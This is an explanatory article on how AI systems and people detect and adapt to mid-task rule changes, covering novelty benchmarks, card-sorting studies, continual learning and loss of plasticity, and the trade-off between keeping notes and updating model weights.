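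How AI systems compare with people depends as much on which people are chosen as on which model. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is about twice what the average tester managed on the public games, and the best students in Singapore reached a peak almost twice as high as the average student's. On these tests, the leading models now learn faster than the average participant and about as well as the best ones. In March, they scored close to zero in the same kind of comparison.

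If someone held Rohrer's match today with a newly invented game, the model would probably beat most people after ten practice games each. Like an adult, it would draw on an enormous store of prior knowledge, but its cost would be much higher. The result would be less certain for a game that took weeks to learn or gave no clear score. The longest human trial here, on Earthborne Rangers, allowed at most 60 hours of play, which is less than two weeks in a new job.

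## What happens when the world changes in the middle of a task?

The rules of the games in the learning tests stayed the same while people and models practised. Rohrer also wanted a harder test, in which the world "changed in some fundamental way" during the task. A player in such a test has to learn the rules and then discover that one of them no longer holds.

### A key that stops working

*A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) divides the problem into three steps: detecting the change, characterising it and accommodating it. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) adds that a system should ideally carry over what it already knew, so that it learns far faster than it would with full retraining.

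Suppose a player has opened 20 red doors with red keys, and the next red door stays shut. Locks in this game jam one time in 20, and before trying this door the player thought there was a 1% chance that the rules had just changed. After one failure, that chance rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. A second failure raises it to 80% and a third to 99%, so it makes sense to try the key again before concluding that the rules have changed.

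The player still doesn't know what changed. This lock may be broken, red keys may have stopped working, or the colours may have swapped. The player can tell these apart by trying the red key on another red door and a blue key on this one. If the blue key works, the player switches keys and keeps everything else, including the map.

A deep Q-network would handle this badly, even if it kept training during the game. With *α* at 0.1, each failed attempt multiplies its estimated value for using the red key by 0.9, so the estimate takes seven failures to fall from 1 to below a half. The estimate would fall faster with *α* at 0.5, but then a single jammed lock would halve it. The network also learns nothing about the blue key from these failures.

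### DARPA's programme

In February 2019, the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme on this problem called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, or SAIL-ON (DARPA, 2019). USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) gives its dates as November 2019 to 2023.

DARPA's call for proposals *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defines novelty as a situation that breaks a stated or unstated assumption about the environment, the agents in it or how they interact. One example is a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild. DARPA complained that researchers often invented the surprises that their own systems then handled, so it paid some teams to build programs that generate changes and others to build systems that had to cope with them.

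The test worlds included Monopoly, the physics game Angry Birds, a Minecraft-like world where the agent makes a pogo stick, and CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly platform, which keeps the game software separate from the players so that developers cannot anticipate the changes.

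A trial starts with normal games and switches permanently to changed ones at a random point. The system passes the detection test if it raises the alarm after the change and never before it. If the change comes in game 30, an alarm in game 33 counts as a delay of four games, while an alarm in game 12 means the system fails that trial. Testers score recovery separately, by how often the system wins or completes its task after the change.

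*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for Monopoly. Each trial had 100 games against three simple programs, so a player no better than those programs would win about 25% of normal games.

| Change | Detected | Games won | Games won by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% | 64% |
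| Rents, mortgage rates and similar values (medium) | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Positions and colour groups of properties (hard) | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| New kinds of property or action (hard) | 48% | 29% | 43% |

The agent detected only a third of the hard changes to the board's layout, yet it won more often than before. It could do this because it read many values, such as rents, from the current state of the game and put them into a formula. A change to those values therefore altered its decisions whether or not it detected the change. New kinds of property or action were much harder, presumably because the formula had no terms for them.

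This agent was the best at Monopoly on most measures, and it was not a deep network. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had decided against training a large network in advance because they did not know which changes to prepare it for. They argued that earlier Monopoly networks would need retraining even after a simple change in rents. They report no human scores.

### Angry Birds with altered physics

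In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) did test people, using a game in which the player fires birds at pigs with a slingshot. They made eight changes to the game, such as turning gravity upside down, making wooden wheels magnetic and moving the slingshot to the other side. They applied each change to five kinds of problem, such as rolling or dropping something onto a pig.

The 47 participants, none of them experienced players, correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first changed level. The best program correctly detected it in about 45%, with an average delay of about eight levels. People had an advantage because the researchers asked them after every level whether they had noticed anything new.

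The deep Q-networks had an easier task, since the testers told them when the change came. They also played 40 changed levels, while each person played four. The success rates below are averages over all eight changes for the second half of those levels.

| Player | Success after the change |
|---|---|
| People | 84% |
| Deep Q-network, frozen | 15% |
| Deep Q-network, still training | 19% |
| Deep Q-network with an adaptation component | 44% |

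Forty levels of further training barely helped, because this kind of network needs far more examples to change its behaviour. The adaptation component, NAPPING, did much better by changing the network's trained choices only where they had stopped working. On the levels with magnetic wheels, the network with NAPPING beat people, 75% to 69%, though it had ten times as many levels to learn in.

All the networks scored close to zero when gravity was inverted or the slingshot was moved, while people scored over 90%. But the networks aimed with a supplied trajectory calculator designed for normal conditions, and they had no way to correct it, so part of their failure came from the calculator.

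### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

Psychologists have used a simpler version of Rohrer's test since the 1940s. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards by colour, shape or number and hears only "right" or "wrong". After a series of correct answers, the rule changes without notice. The usual clinical version has six rules to find, and healthy adults generally find most or all of them. Patients with frontal lobe damage often find fewer and keep sorting by the old rule.

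Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave a version of it to ten AI models and 11 people. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row. The easy version had six rules to find in at most 64 cards, and the hard one had eight in at most 96. A rule completed in *g* cards scored 5/*g*, and an unfinished rule scored 0.

Even a player who makes no avoidable mistakes gets the first card wrong after each change, unless they see it coming. With three possible rules, two then remain, and the player picks the right one half the time. The new rule takes six or seven cards, which gives an average score of 0.77. With a fourth possible rule, as in the hard version, the average is 0.72. (This ignores cards that fit several rules at once.)

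The people averaged 0.78, so they must have found nearly every rule and made few avoidable mistakes. They scored 0.84 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, as the models always could. The record may have helped them notice that the rule changed after every fifth correct answer.

The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched or beat people when the cards were given as text. The models scored lower when the cards were pictures. Weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they drifted away from it or returned to one that the feedback had already ruled out. Automatic notes restating the current guess seemed to help on the hard picture version, but the effect just missed statistical significance.

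Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* found that every model was much less accurate than people, and that seeing more of the new rule did not make models less likely to keep using the old one. In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu found that models could match people if they got the cards as text and reasoned step by step. The 2026 results support the second study for the strongest models.

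But descriptions of the card-sorting test are all over the internet. A model that recognises the test can predict that the rule will change, which a patient in a clinic can't, so a test with unfamiliar rules is better evidence.

### Hidden changes in newer tests

Wang, Lai and colleagues built such a test in October (*AdaExploreBench*, 2026). The agent sees cases from a field such as healthcare or manufacturing, each described by several numbers, and picks one of four responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule decides which response is best. The agent can make up its own cases to see how each response would do. Partway through, the rule changes so that one number no longer matters, another matters in its place, and a third has the opposite effect from before.

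In this table, random choices would score 0 and perfect performance would score 100. Missing a change or reporting one that did not happen lowers the "change identified" figure.

| Model | Score | Change identified | Cases it made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 64% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 48% | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53 | 45% | 113 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 10% | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 6% | 5 |

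Removing the change raised scores by only 6 points on average. GPT-6 Sol hardly improved, so most of its shortfall came from not fully working out the rule in the first place. DeepSeek's model gained almost 15 points, so the change was a bigger problem for it. Wang and colleagues give no human scores and did not test the strongest models of the autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, show more clearly which step goes wrong. They took computer tasks that GPT-5.5 could do and changed something its method relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The change was in place from the start, so this isn't quite Rohrer's test, but it broke an assumption the agent brought to the task. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 97% to 75%.

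GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each noticed that something was wrong in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 then found the cause and changed its method in 78%, but Grok did so in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed. Telling the models about the change in advance recovered about 72% of the lost performance, which suggests that diagnosing the problem is harder for them than devising a new method.

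Practice at coping with changes also helps. Ordinary training on computer tasks raised a small model's success on changed tasks only from 7% to 11%. When half of the training tasks contained a hidden change, the model succeeded on about 28% of changed tasks and did just as well on unchanged ones. The changes in the final test were new to it, so it had learned something general about recovering from surprises.

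### Why the weights stay frozen

In nearly all these tests, the models adapted without any change to their weights. Companies normally run models this way too. A developer trains and tests a model, then serves the same frozen copy to everyone. Whatever the model works out during a job stays in its text or notes.

There are good reasons for this. New training can overwrite old abilities, as in the steering example, and invalidate earlier safety tests. Users can also train a model to behave badly. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Storage is also a problem. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, so keeping a separate copy for each of a million users would be impractical, although engineers can instead store a much smaller set of adjustments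 for each user.

Continual learning, or training that continues while a system is in use, could make a lesson permanent so that the model doesn't have to reread it every time. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a system should, like the immune system, get better at handling changes rather than merely withstand them.

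### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting, networks trained for a very long time can lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported this finding in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2024.

Researchers trained a network to tell two kinds of photograph apart, then trained the same network on thousands more pairs, one after another. Its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a single layer of weighted sums achieves. Each score covered only the pair the network had just studied, so the drop was not caused by forgetting earlier pairs.

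One cause is "dead" units, which output 0 whatever the input. The edge detector described earlier had a bias of −0.1. If training ever pushed the bias down to −1.1, the sum would be negative for every possible picture, because the brightness of two pixels can differ by at most 1, and the unit would always output 0. Small changes to its weights would then have no effect on the error, so training would stop adjusting them and the unit would never recover. Over thousands of tasks, more and more units can die this way. Other weights grow very large, which also slows learning.

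The remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the network's output. Occasionally it resets one of the least useful units, giving it new random input weights and setting its output weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then protects the unit from another reset for a while, so that it has time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning new pairs without the decline.

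These were small networks trained on thousands of separate tasks, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a large language model that gets occasional updates. Researchers were still working on the theory in 2026, in papers such as *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*.

### Updating weights in use

Some recent experiments have let language models change their own weights. In June 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write out what followed from it and train on its own writing. Without seeing the passage again, the model then answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the researchers added passages one by one, the model got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

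Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reduced this problem a few months later. They taught a model new facts and measured how far its score on older questions fell. Ordinary training lowered the score by 89%. The drop was 11% when they gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts equally well both ways.

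At least one company has updated weights continually in a product. In September 2025, the makers of the programming tool Cursor said they retrained its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Everyone got the same new weights, so the model adapted to its users as a group and not to a change in one person's project.

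### Notes or new weights?

One view is that notes and a long context are enough. Even with frozen weights, the strongest models adapt well to card sorting and new games. Notes are also easier to manage than weights, because a person can read, correct or delete them. This view fits Greg Brockman's remark that where a model stores its memories is a detail.

On the other view, lasting change needs new weights, because a written lesson helps only if the model finds it at the right moment and applies it. Epoch AI found that a ready-made strategy guide helped the models of July only modestly. Some lessons are also hard to write down. In the Angry Birds study, people usually noticed a change at once but needed several more tries when adapting required an accurate shot. A full record of experience would also be too long for a model to reread before each decision. If an hour of work produces 10,000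 tokens of text, a working year of 2,000 hours produces 20 million. The model therefore has to rely on summaries, which can mislead it, as happened in the gem game.

Notes are probably enough for a change that fits in a sentence, such as "blue keys now open red doors". The case for updating the weights is stronger for a job with thousands of small lessons, but there is little evidence because most of the tests last hours rather than months.

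Wiping the notes and retesting the model would show where the lessons were stored, but it would not settle the matter, because a person who works well from a notebook has still adapted. A better test would give two copies of one model the same long job, such as handling insurance claims under rules that they have to discover. Both copies would keep notes and have the same computing budget, but only one would also update its weights each night. Halfway through, the testers would change a tenth of the rules without notice. They would then count errors on the changed and unchanged rules separately, and repeat the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 rules.

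If notes are enough, the two copies should do about equally well however many rules there are. If lasting change needs new weights, the frozen copy should fall further behind as the number of rules grows, even when its notes contain the right lesson. If the other copy made more errors on the unchanged rules, that would show that its updates had caused forgetting. A group of new employees doing the same job would provide the human baseline.
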